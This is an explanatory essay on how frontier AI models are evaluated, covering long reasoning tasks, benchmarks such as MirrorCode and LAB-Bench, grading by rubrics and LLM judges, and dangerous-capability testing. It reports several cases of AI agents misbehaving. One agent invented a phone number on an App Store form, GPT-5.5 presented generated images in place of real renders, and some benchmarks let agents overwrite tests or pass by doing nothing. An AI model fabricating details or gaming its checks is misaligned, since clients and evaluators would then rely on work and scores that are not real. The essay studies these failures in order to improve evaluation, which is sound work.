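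| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) of 0.90, and it put GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in the right order. But someone relying on it to decide whether to give GPT-5.5 a client's project would have expected almost three times as much acceptable work as the model delivered.

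In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver a 3D model with realistic pictures of it. The pictures looked good, but GPT-5.5 had made them with an image generator, and the 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D file.

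## What does a reasoning-intensive task look like?

Evaluators can build very different tasks from the same subject. Take a laboratory test of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. A student mixes lactase from a fungus with ONPG, a colourless compound. The enzyme splits ONPG and releases a yellow dye, so the colour shows how active the enzyme is. This kind of lactase works best in acid, and the student runs the test at pH 4.5. After half an hour the mixture is still colourless.

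### One failed experiment, four tasks

The story could continue as a multiple-choice question. The student adds sodium carbonate, which makes the mixture alkaline, and it turns yellow at once. Why was the mixture colourless before?

(A) The enzyme needs alkali to work  (B) The dye is colourless in acid  (C) The enzyme needs sodium  (D) The student left out the ONPG

The answer is B. Elimination alone narrows the choice to B and C, because the enzyme works best in acid, according to the question, and there would be no dye without ONPG.

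If the evaluator removes the options, the model has to produce the explanation itself. But the question still contains the decisive clue that the colour appeared when the mixture became alkaline.

An open question can leave that clue out: "My lactase test at pH 4.5 stayed colourless. Give two likely causes and one quick test that would tell them apart." The model has to work out that the enzyme may be inactive, or that it may have worked while the acid kept the dye colourless. It also has to propose a test, such as adding sodium carbonate to the tube. The grading guidance could give full marks for two plausible causes and a test that separates them, and part marks for the causes alone.

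In a task lasting several hours, the evaluator could give the model a code interpreter and the lab's written procedure, notes and colour readings for 12 batches of lactase tablets. The model has to report which batches have spoiled and plan any repeat measurements. Six batches read zero, so the model may conclude that they have spoiled. But a fresh tablet measured the same day also reads zero, and that day's notes don't mention sodium carbonate. A careful solver would withdraw the first conclusion and ask the lab to measure the six batches again. The instructions don't mention any problem, so the task tests whether the model can recover from its own error.

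Recovering from mistakes matters more as tasks get longer because mistakes can compound over many steps, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each dependent on the one before, and a model gets each step right 98% of the time. It finishes without an error only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). If it notices and repairs half of its errors, it succeeds about 60% of the time.

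A model could also fail the long version for reasons unrelated to enzymes, such as misreading a column in the file. An evaluator who gives the same model all four versions can see where it starts to fail.

### Long tasks that need little reasoning

METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. It treats searching a ten-million-word text for one fact the same way.

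In the lactase task, 12 people could each copy the readings for one batch into a table. But they couldn't divide up the work of explaining why six batches read zero, because that requires comparing the batches with the fresh tablet and the notes.

### Expert questions and research problems

The UK AI Security Institute's open-ended questions resemble the third lactase task. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report that the institute has written hundreds of them. A model typically answers each question five times, and the institute averages the grades. It also counts refusals separately from wrong answers. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and declines to answer 25, its score is 60% on all the questions but 80% on those it attempted, and the second figure is closer to what the model knows.

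RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning research problems, is closer to the fourth task. METR combines it with other software tasks to estimate time horizons. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the combined set has about 230 tasks in 80 families of related problems, and a model typically attempts each task eight times. People and models generally get the same instructions and tools, and a program can score the results.

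METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that used a problem of this kind. Participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 as an assistant. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The study measured what a person and a model achieved together, so it doesn't show how well either model would have done alone.

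In September 2026 METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, using a machine-learning task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this judgement mainly on this one task and on information from Anthropic, so the judgement is much less reliable than an average over 230 tasks.

The time a person needs for a task is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. METR found that on tasks that take a skilled person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

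### Rebuilding whole programs

In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with METR, a model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. The model can run the original and read its documentation. It has a command line and a text editor but no internet access. The 25 programs include file utilities, compression tools and interpreters for programming languages.

The rebuilt program must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. The model never sees about a third of these tests, so it can't pass by storing the expected outputs in a table. Epoch AI also told agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded with the current setup.

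One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch believes that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt almost all of it in 14 hours. The best AI-written versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only on a rare case in a command for handling dates.

When Epoch launched the benchmark, Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Stronger models have come out since.

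The original programs are open source, so models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorisation can't explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

MirrorCode tasks are also unusually well specified, because the model can run the original program to check how its own version should behave. A developer building a new product for a client has no original to run, and working out what the client wants may be the hardest part of the job.

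### Problems nobody has solved

*FrontierMath: Open Problems*, also from Epoch, consists of research problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Problems with known answers leave little room to measure the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the original FrontierMath.

A program can sometimes check an answer that nobody knew beforehand. Until 2019, for example, no one had found three whole numbers whose cubes add up to 42. Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland then found them with a huge computer search. Each number has 17 digits, but a computer can cube and add them in an instant. Epoch AI looks for problems that are similarly hard to solve but easy to check, and admits that they are difficult to devise.

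A model can't have memorised the answer to an unsolved problem, at least until someone publishes a solution. Evaluators also don't need to compare a success with human performance, since people have already failed to solve the problem. Failures are harder to interpret because nobody knows how difficult the problem is. Epoch therefore doubts that a simple accuracy figure suits these problems, and sees each problem as a case study.

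### Publishing an app

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) argues for testing agents on a few long, messy, real-world tasks. In a typical open-world evaluation, the agent deals with real services or users on a task that would take a person days or weeks. People may help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. Researchers then read the agent's logs rather than relying on a single score.

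The researchers began their project, CRUX, by asking an agent to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy to see how the agent would handle certificates, a privacy policy, Apple's forms and the review process. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail.

The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app and submit it to Apple, which approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times. Four of these were because of Apple's rules, the researchers' own release check or a software crash, and the other was because the agent couldn't find login details it had already received.

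A pass/fail score would have missed problems that were visible in the logs and the app itself. The agent made up a phone number when filling in Apple's form. Apple also approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing.

Almost all of the ten days was spent checking whether Apple had replied, so the run took far less reasoning than its length suggests. The waiting was still informative because, without being asked, the agent handed the checks to helper agents and kept shorter notes, which cut its running cost by about 90%.

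Kapoor and colleagues accept that a single run can't rank models or show how reliable they are. An agent that usually fails, succeeding on only one attempt in five, still has a 20% chance of succeeding on that run. The result does show that an agent can publish an app with very little help. They warned Apple four weeks before announcing the result, because agents might soon submit apps in large numbers.

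### Writing a good task

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen advise writers to consider a question's relevance, perspective, clarity and originality. A question is relevant if a correct answer would be informative. The UK institute starts from a possible harm, identifies the abilities that would contribute to it, and writes questions about those abilities.

Perspective means who is asking the question. The institute often finds that writers' questions sound like an exam. An examiner would state the pH of the lactase mixture, while a beginner might only complain that the enzyme is dead, wrongly assuming that no colour means no reaction. If the evaluation is about beginners, the question could include that misconception and leave the model to correct it.

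A clear question asks for everything the grading guidance requires. If the guidance requires two causes, the question must ask for two. Extra facts in the guidance can also cause grading errors. For example, if a question asks only for the name of the UK prime minister but the guidance also gives the election date, an automated grader may mark down an answer that gives just the name.

A question is original if a quick web search won't answer it and models haven't seen it in training. The short lactase questions would probably fail this requirement, because sodium carbonate is a standard step in such tests. The version with 12 batches would do better, since its notes and readings exist nowhere else.

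The institute then has people, AI models or both answer the draft questions. It reviews the answers and revises the questions and guidance together, usually for two or three rounds. If the answers are hard to grade, the guidance probably needs revising.

Tasks with tools can go wrong in other ways too. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, asked for a script without stating where to save it, but the grading program checked only one location, so a model could write a perfect script and still fail. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task to prove that it is solvable. It also says that a task is probably broken if a leading model fails it in all of many attempts. Neither check helps with unsolved problems, which have no reference solution and which every model may fail at first.

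Models can also find solutions that the task's writer didn't foresee. In a simulated flight booking, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, but the test marked its solution as a failure.

### Choosing and paying people for comparison

A human baseline depends on which people the evaluator chooses and what time and tools they get. The UK institute notes that experts with plenty of time and web access approximate the best that people can do, while novices under time pressure are closer to an average user without AI. The institute agrees on the baseline in advance with the people who will use the results, so that everyone knows whether a model that beats it would be a cause for concern.

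Payment can distort a baseline too. Suppose participants earn £5 per answer and another £20 if it is right. Someone who spends an hour on a hard question with a 30% chance of success can expect £11. Someone who types a wrong answer every two minutes earns £150 an hour. When the institute paid in a similar way, some people who found a question too hard entered a short wrong answer and moved on. For large studies, it now asks colleagues how they would cheat the payment scheme. It also prefers to work with people it has known for a long time.

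METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes a task in two hours and another in eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or four hours. A third person who gives up doesn't change the result, although the failure suggests the task is harder than the four-hour figure implies.

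When ErnestScribbler (2026) tried to account for such failures in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the models' time horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. So the baselines affect claims about how long a task a model can handle much more than claims about how fast models are improving.

According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the METR participants who worked on the RE-Bench problems could also use language models. This probably made them faster, which makes the tasks look shorter and lowers the models' time horizons.

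### What funders and testers ask for

Coefficient Giving wants a benchmark to have construct validity in both directions, meaning that models with high scores do well at the real work and models with low scores do badly. A good way to achieve this is to copy professionals' tasks and provide the tools they use. A test may include smaller subtasks to tell weak models apart, but a model should have to work out the subtasks and their order by itself to score highly. By this standard, the long lactase task shouldn't include an instruction to compare each batch with the fresh tablet.

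In 2023 the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, wanted the hardest tasks in a benchmark to take a typical expert a few hours or more. By 2025 it was asking for tasks that would take a leading expert days.

Coefficient Giving also prefers scores that rise gradually as models improve. By contrast, Epoch counts a MirrorCode task as solved only if the program passes every test, so a version of gotree that passes 2,000 of 2,001 tests counts the same as one that passes none. The 2023 call suggested several ways to give partial credit. An expert could rate how close the model came, or a person could help the model when it got stuck and count how often it needed help. The evaluator could also start the model from a half-finished task. Some tasks already have a natural scale, such as the running time of the fine-tuning script.

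Epoch AI's rule is that a new reasoning test should drop at least one feature of older ones, which were text-only, short, easy to grade, and within experts' ability.

To test models on more than text, Epoch's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product, labelled them, and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models got around 40% right. People seem to complete the task in well under half an hour.

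MirrorCode's tasks are long but still easy to grade. Epoch also suggests a long series of games of a card game such as Magic: The Gathering, in which a player improves from one game to the next.

When a task is hard to grade, evaluators can sometimes use people who already judge human work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI models' solutions by the same criteria they used for human contestants. Epoch proposes trying the same with law reviews and short-story contests.

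Open Problems goes beyond what experts can do. Tasks with no natural upper limit, such as making a numerical program run faster, also go beyond it because a model can keep improving after it beats the best person.

Following Epoch's rule leaves more room for scores to rise, but it doesn't guarantee that a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a model that can match furniture parts to a manual may still be unable to assemble the furniture.

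### Getting the best out of a model

Elicitation affects results more on these tasks than on a multiple-choice test because the tester has more to set up. The tester chooses the tools, the instructions, the number of attempts and the scaffold, which is the software that lets a model take actions and see their results. Any of these choices could be the reason a model fails.

The UK institute tunes its methods separately for each model, since a prompt that helps one may not help another. To avoid tuning them to the test, it divides the questions into three sets. It takes worked examples for the prompt from one set and compares methods on another. It then runs the best combination on the remaining questions. METR similarly chooses a scaffold on a small set of practice tasks before it runs the main ones.

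A reasoning-intensive task also needs a large enough computing budget. Many software tests allow a model only a few dollars' worth of computing, even for work that would take a person weeks. Epoch let one MirrorCode run continue for 19 days. A much smaller budget would have stopped the model early, and the result would have looked like a lack of ability.

The number of attempts can change the result just as much. A model that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. The 98% figure suits a tester who wants to know whether the model can do the task at all, while a company whose customers will use the model needs the 42% figure.

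Instructions meant to bring out a model's ability can also change its behaviour in other ways. Kapoor and colleagues wanted their agent to ask for help when it really needed to. It could ask for help with obstacles such as CAPTCHAs, but they told it that they were testing it and would count any help it could have avoided. They suspect that these instructions also encouraged it to invent the phone number instead of asking for one.

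## How are answers graded when there are no options?

Much of the work of writing a multiple-choice question goes into the wrong options, but a program can then mark any number of replies. Without options, evaluators avoid that work but have to grade replies that can take any form. If a model tells the student with the colourless lactase tube to "make it less acidic", the grader must decide whether that answer is as good as suggesting sodium carbonate.

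Evaluators can grade a response by answer matching when a short reference answer covers everything a correct response needs. For longer answers and agentic tasks, they use programs that check the result, rubrics that a model applies, LLM judges and human experts, often in combination.

### Programs that check the result

A checking program looks for a specific result, such as the right number, repaired software that passes its tests, or a reservation in an airline's database. Anthropic recommends such programs wherever they work, because they are fast and cheap and give reproducible results. But a program checks only what its writer thought of, so it can reject good work and accept bad work.

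In CORE-Bench, a model must reproduce the results of published research from the original code. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, partly because the grading program rejected 96.12 when the listed answer was 96.124991. The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold. In some of METR's tasks, agents were instructed to reach a certain score but passed only if they exceeded it, so models that followed the instructions lost points.

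OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions don't mention, while others check so little that an incomplete solution passes. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark in place of SWE-bench Verified.

The true share of broken tasks could be higher. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and engineers judged 249 of those to be broken, but nobody reviewed the other 445 as closely. Faulty tests can raise scores as well as lower them. The best model passed 80% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

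Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten popular benchmarks. In seven, an agent could complete tasks without the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. The grading in seven of the ten could accept failed work or reject good work. The table shows some of the errors they measured.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
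| τ-bench (airline customer service) | Doing nothing counts as success when a request is impossible | An agent that returns only empty replies scores 38% |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers but not the size or layout of the data | Scores 31 points too high |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on websites) | An attack counts if a certain command appears in a log, even if it never ran | Scores 32.5 points too high |
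| WebArena (using websites) | Grading accepts irrelevant additions and some empty replies | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (tasks in a web browser) | Changes to real websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | Scores 28 points too low |
| SWE-Lancer (paid software work) | Agents can overwrite the tests | 100% is possible without solving a task |

On τ-bench, the agent that did nothing beat one built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. The 38% and 100% figures show how much an agent could gain from the flaws, but they don't measure how much the models on the leaderboards did gain. The KernelBench figure, by contrast, comes from rechecking code that an AI system had written. Capable agents sometimes try to find out how they are scored, so a flaw that no model has used yet may matter later.

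### Rubrics

A rubric divides one large judgement into several smaller ones. Here is a possible rubric for the open lactase question, which asked for two likely causes and a quick test to tell them apart.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that the enzyme may be inactive | 3 |
| Says that the acid may be keeping the dye colourless | 5 |
| Proposes a test that would tell these causes apart | 4 |
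| Tells the student to throw the enzyme away without testing it | −6 |

The grader, usually a language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the highest possible total, which is 12 here. An answer that gives both causes but no test earns 8 points, or 67%. If it also tells the student to throw the enzyme away, the score drops to 2 points, or 17%.

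HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, works in much the same way. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that a language model generated most of the conversations, so the questions are less natural than readers might expect given the number of physicians.

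*HealthBench* compared its grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians on 60,896 examples. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that the grader matched or beat the physicians' average agreement in five of the seven subject areas. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts the test for Japan, ran a smaller comparison on 52 of the original English cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between its graders and physicians was about 0.67, compared with 0.73 among the physicians themselves.

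These comparisons measure how well a model applies the criteria, but not whether the criteria cover everything important. Suppose an answer to the lactase question gives both causes and a good test, then advises the student to boil the enzyme to sterilise it. Boiling would destroy the enzyme, but the answer would still score 100% because no criterion mentions heat.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often medical rubrics miss such errors. They had one model insert a single error, such as a wrong dose, into each of another model's answers to HealthBench questions, then graded both versions with the same rubric. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the inserted errors, and 80% of their reviews found that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

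The original and altered answers most often got the same score. Counting a tie as half, Farrow and colleagues found that the original scored higher 60% of the time on HealthBench, where random scoring would give 50%. HealthBench Professional, a related test with only about two criteria per question, did little better than chance. Wrong doses were among the errors that rubrics caught least often, although the clinicians agreed that they mattered.

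A model that searched for evidence on each claim caught some of the missed errors. In a set of pairs of answers with tied scores, it flagged about 78% of the inserted errors. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the unaltered answers, and nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong.

### Grading a research project

Long tasks need far more criteria. In Starace, Jaffe and colleagues' *PaperBench* (2025), an agent must reproduce the experiments in a machine-learning paper by writing the code from scratch. The rubrics for the 20 papers, which OpenAI developed with the papers' authors, contain 8,316 pass/fail items in total. Each rubric is a tree that divides the project into its main results, then keeps dividing those until an expert can check each item in under 15 minutes.

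The score of each branch is the weighted average of the scores below it:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s is the score of each part and w is its weight. The long lactase task could have two branches, with a weight of 3 for the analysis and 1 for the plan to repeat measurements. An agent that gets 60% on the analysis and 100% on the plan scores (3 × 0.6 + 1 × 1)/4, or 70% overall.

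Before grading, PaperBench runs the agent's code on a fresh computer. The rubric then gives separate credit for writing the code, running it and getting results that match the paper, so an agent can get some credit for good code that crashes. When the rubric covered only the written code, OpenAI's o1 scored 43%, compared with 24% on the full test.

Human experts needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt, so Starace and colleagues used a language model to grade instead. They compared its decisions with expert grades on five partial reproductions. Its F1 score, which accounts for both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected items, was 0.83. A perfect score is 1, and random grading gets 0.49. The model's accuracy was also 83%.

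Errors at this rate don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a grader gets a share e of the items wrong, whether they should pass or fail. If an agent really meets a share p of the criteria, its expected score is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

If e, the grader's error rate, is 17%, an agent that meets 20% of the criteria scores 30%. It fails most of the criteria, so the grader wrongly accepts more than it wrongly rejects. An agent that meets 90% scores only 76%. Such errors make weak and strong agents look more alike, and adding more criteria doesn't remove the effect.

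Researchers disagree about whether the grader should judge each criterion separately. *RubricEval* (2026) found that judging criteria separately was more accurate than judging a whole checklist together, though well-known models still struggled with hard items. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods on four benchmarks with expert grades. A single rubric gave the best results, and splitting it into criteria gave consistently worse ones. *RubricEval* tested whether answers followed instructions, so the best method may depend on the task.

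### LLM judges

An LLM judge gives an answer a mark or picks the better of two answers. This is quick to set up because nobody has to write grading guidance for each question. But without guidance, a judge may reject the best answer to the lactase question if it lacks the information that the dye loses its colour in acid.

Judges can also respond to things unrelated to an answer's quality. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* notes that judges tend to give higher marks to models from their own family and may prefer longer answers or a particular style. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) add in *Judge Reliability Harness* that a judge's verdicts can change with the wording of its instructions.

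A judge that gives its own family higher marks isn't necessarily biased, since those models may be better. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, propose using a statistical model to separate such effects. A simple version is

log-odds of a pass = b₀ + b₁M + b₂F + b₃MF

M is 1 if a language model (the judge) graded the answer and 0 if a person did. F is 1 if the answer came from a model in the judge's family and 0 otherwise. Suppose people pass 60% of the answers from each group, while the judge passes 75% of its own family's answers and 60% of the other models'. With the judge grading, the odds of passing are then 3 to 1 for its own family and 1.5 to 1 for the others. b₃ measures this bias, which doubles the family's odds of passing relative to human grading.

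### Human experts

Experts can notice a good solution or a serious mistake that nobody anticipated, so evaluators use their grades to check the other grading methods. But experts are expensive and often disagree. In the validation of *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians' scores for the same case differed by about 24 percentage points on average. In the study by Farrow and colleagues, two clinicians judged whether each inserted error would change a patient's care, and they agreed on only 69% of the errors.

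METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares a checking program with expert reviewers. Four maintainers, who decide which changes go into a software project, reviewed 296 changes written by AI models for SWE-bench Verified. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change.

To see how strict the maintainers were, METR also showed them 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided all acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34% got an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their automatic test scores. Without it, the gap was 35 points.

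METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests. Some of those changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests don't check.

The gap doesn't prove that the models couldn't write acceptable code, because they had only one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the work. The study also tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers may have recognised some of the adopted changes, which would have made the 68% baseline too high and the adjusted gap too large.

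### Calibrating an automatic grader

The UK institute's automatic grader reasons step by step and then marks an answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or a refusal. It must treat the written guidance as complete and not bring in outside information. This rule makes grading more consistent, but the grader may reject a good solution that is missing from the guidance.

A grader that worked well on older models may struggle with the answers of a new one. When a model is much stronger than earlier ones or comes from an unfamiliar family, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen report, experts typically grade 50 of its answers for each set of questions. The institute then compares their grades with the automatic ones, using Krippendorff's alpha:

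α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between graders, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Like Scott's π, alpha is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. But alpha can also treat a disagreement between "correct" and "incorrect" as worse than one between "correct" and "partially correct".

Suppose the three grades are equally common, and a disagreement counts as 1 if the grades are one step apart and 4 if they are two steps apart. An expert and the automatic grader agree on 42 of 50 answers, differ by one step on seven, and differ by two steps on one. The observed disagreement, Dₒ, is then (7 + 4)/50, or 0.22. The disagreement expected by chance, Dₑ, is about 1.33, so alpha is about 0.84. The institute typically gets values between 0.75 and 0.90 on its finished question sets.

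A grader with a high alpha can still be biased. If it is slightly too strict with every model, it will usually still rank them correctly, but not if it is too strict only with a certain company's models. The institute therefore also compares the share of answers that experts mark as correct with the share that the grader does, separately for answers from people and from each AI system. It hasn't found that its graders favour their own answers, perhaps because detailed guidance makes grading less subjective.

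Comparing a grader with experts on fifty answers is enough to find a large problem but not a small one. If the grader agrees with the experts on 90% of the answers, the true agreement rate could easily be anywhere from about 80% to 97%.

Longer answers are harder to grade. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a test in which the UK institute asked models to write a plan for genetically engineering a petunia to resist a pesticide. An automatic grader scored each plan from 0 to 10 and treated scores of at least 5 as feasible. It graded each plan ten times, and the institute used the median. But when experts checked a small sample of the plans the grader had rated feasible, they lowered the scores of more than 70%.

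The usual reason was that the plan didn't name the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant. The rubric required the name, but the automatic grader often didn't mark plans down for leaving it out. Grading each plan ten times couldn't fix this, because the grader repeated the same error. The institute could make the rubric stricter, or drop the requirement if experts decided that the name didn't matter. Experts also didn't see the plans that the grader had rejected, so the check couldn't find any that it had scored too low.

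### Correcting the errors

Multiple-choice tests are graded consistently, but their scores may overstate how many problems a model can solve. Free-answer tests can measure the ability evaluators care about more accurately, but their grades contain errors. Evaluators can estimate those errors by having experts grade some of the answers too.

Prediction-powered inference uses a small sample of expert grades to correct an automatic grader's results. Suppose an automatic grader passes 62% of 1,000 answers. Experts grade a random 100 of them and pass 51, while the automatic grader passed 60 of the same 100. The automatic grader overstated the sample's pass rate by 9 points, so a better estimate for all 1,000 answers is 53%. With only 100 expert grades, the correction could be off by several points, and it will also reproduce any mistakes the experts share.

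Expert checks like these can't correct a multiple-choice score, because the program already marks every reply exactly as the key requires.

*Best Practice*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives outside evaluators similar advice. The network's members include the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Best Practice* recommends validating automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample and checking the grader for bias. Evaluators can also use several judges or rubrics and measure how well they agree.

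The network wants evaluators to decide explicitly whether to automate grading, because automation favours abilities that a machine can easily score. For example, a company that wants code its engineers can maintain may end up measuring only whether the code passes its tests.

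## What can each kind of test show about dangerous capabilities?

Even a perfectly graded test may not show whether a model is dangerous. Before releasing a model, AI developers want to know whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Evaluators can't let people try to build a weapon to see whether they succeed, so they test related skills and infer the risk from the results. How much they can infer depends on the test and on whether the model passed it.

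### Ruling a danger out and ruling it in

An easy test can show that someone lacks an ability, but not that they have it. Someone who can't name the parts of a car engine almost certainly can't rebuild one, but most people who can name the parts couldn't rebuild one either. To show that someone has the ability, an examiner needs a test that people without it hardly ever pass, such as rebuilding an engine.

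Bayes' rule shows how far a result should move an evaluator's estimate:

P(capable, given a pass) = pc / [pc + (1 − p)i]

Here p is the estimated probability, before the test, that the model has the dangerous ability, c is the share of capable models that pass, and i is the share of incapable models that pass. If the model fails, 1 − c and 1 − i replace c and i. The table uses invented numbers, with p set at 20%.

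| Test | Capable models that pass | Incapable models that pass | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 70% | 26% | under 2% |
| Hard | 60% | 2% | 88% | 9% |

After a pass on the easy test, the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.196/(0.196 + 0.56), or 26%, so the evaluator has learned very little. A fail on the same test is much more informative. A pass on the hard test makes it almost certain that the model is dangerous, but a fail still leaves a 9% chance, because many capable models fail too.

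Adding more easy tests doesn't help much. Passing five of them would raise the estimate to 57% if the results were independent, but a model that has learned the textbooks will probably pass all five, so the last four add little to the evidence from the first.

A fail is reassuring only if the model was trying to pass. Suppose one model in five, capable or not, fails the easy test because it refuses to answer. After a fail, the estimated chance that the model is capable would then be 11% instead of under 2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that refusals lowered the model's scores on several biology tests. For those tests, the company used results from an earlier version of the model without the safeguards that make it refuse.

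### Questions about dangerous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark works much like the easy test. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,157 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Specialists worked out how AI might help an attacker at each stage, then wrote questions about knowledge close to what the attacker would need. They left out the most sensitive information so they could publish the test.

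Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. They don't think a model with a high score is necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon requires.

They also defend using a broader set of questions than the private tests that companies were running. Those tests covered a few specific routes to a weapon. A model that fails on one route might succeed on another, so a few hard tasks can miss dangers that thousands of easy questions would pick up.

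Researchers also use WMDP to check "unlearning", a set of methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. This use makes a low score harder to interpret, because a developer who adjusts a method until the score drops may have removed only the knowledge the questions cover and left related knowledge in place.

### Questions about laboratory work

LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, tests research skills such as reading figures, working with DNA sequences and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It came out in 2024 with multiple-choice questions, which its makers chose because they are easier to grade, according to *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026).

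ProtocolQA, one part of LAB-Bench, consists of published procedures into which the question writers have inserted an error. In their Epoch AI assessment, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) doubt that these errors resemble the ones people make in a laboratory. They add that a real attacker could look up the correct procedure. LAB-Bench also covers biology in general, so a high score may only mean that a model is a useful research assistant.

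A low score can also mislead if the model was tested without tools, because an attacker's model would have a search engine. Some LAB-Bench questions are about findings that usually appear in only one research paper. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), models did much better on these questions when they could search a collection that included the right papers.

After models came close to the maximum score on parts of LAB-Bench, Laurent and colleagues replaced it with LABBench2, which has about 1,900 tasks. Most tasks now require the model to write its own answer instead of choosing from options. Questions about figures come in three versions. The model gets the figure, the whole paper, or neither, in which case it has to find the paper itself. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original test. The new tasks are harder in several ways, so the drop doesn't show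 how much the answer options had raised scores on the original.

LABBench2 still uses inserted errors. *K-Bench* (2026) describes a newer test, BenchBench-Protocol, which instead takes its tasks from changes that scientists made to published procedures. It uses a rubric instead of an answer key because a real change to a procedure may have several good alternatives.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

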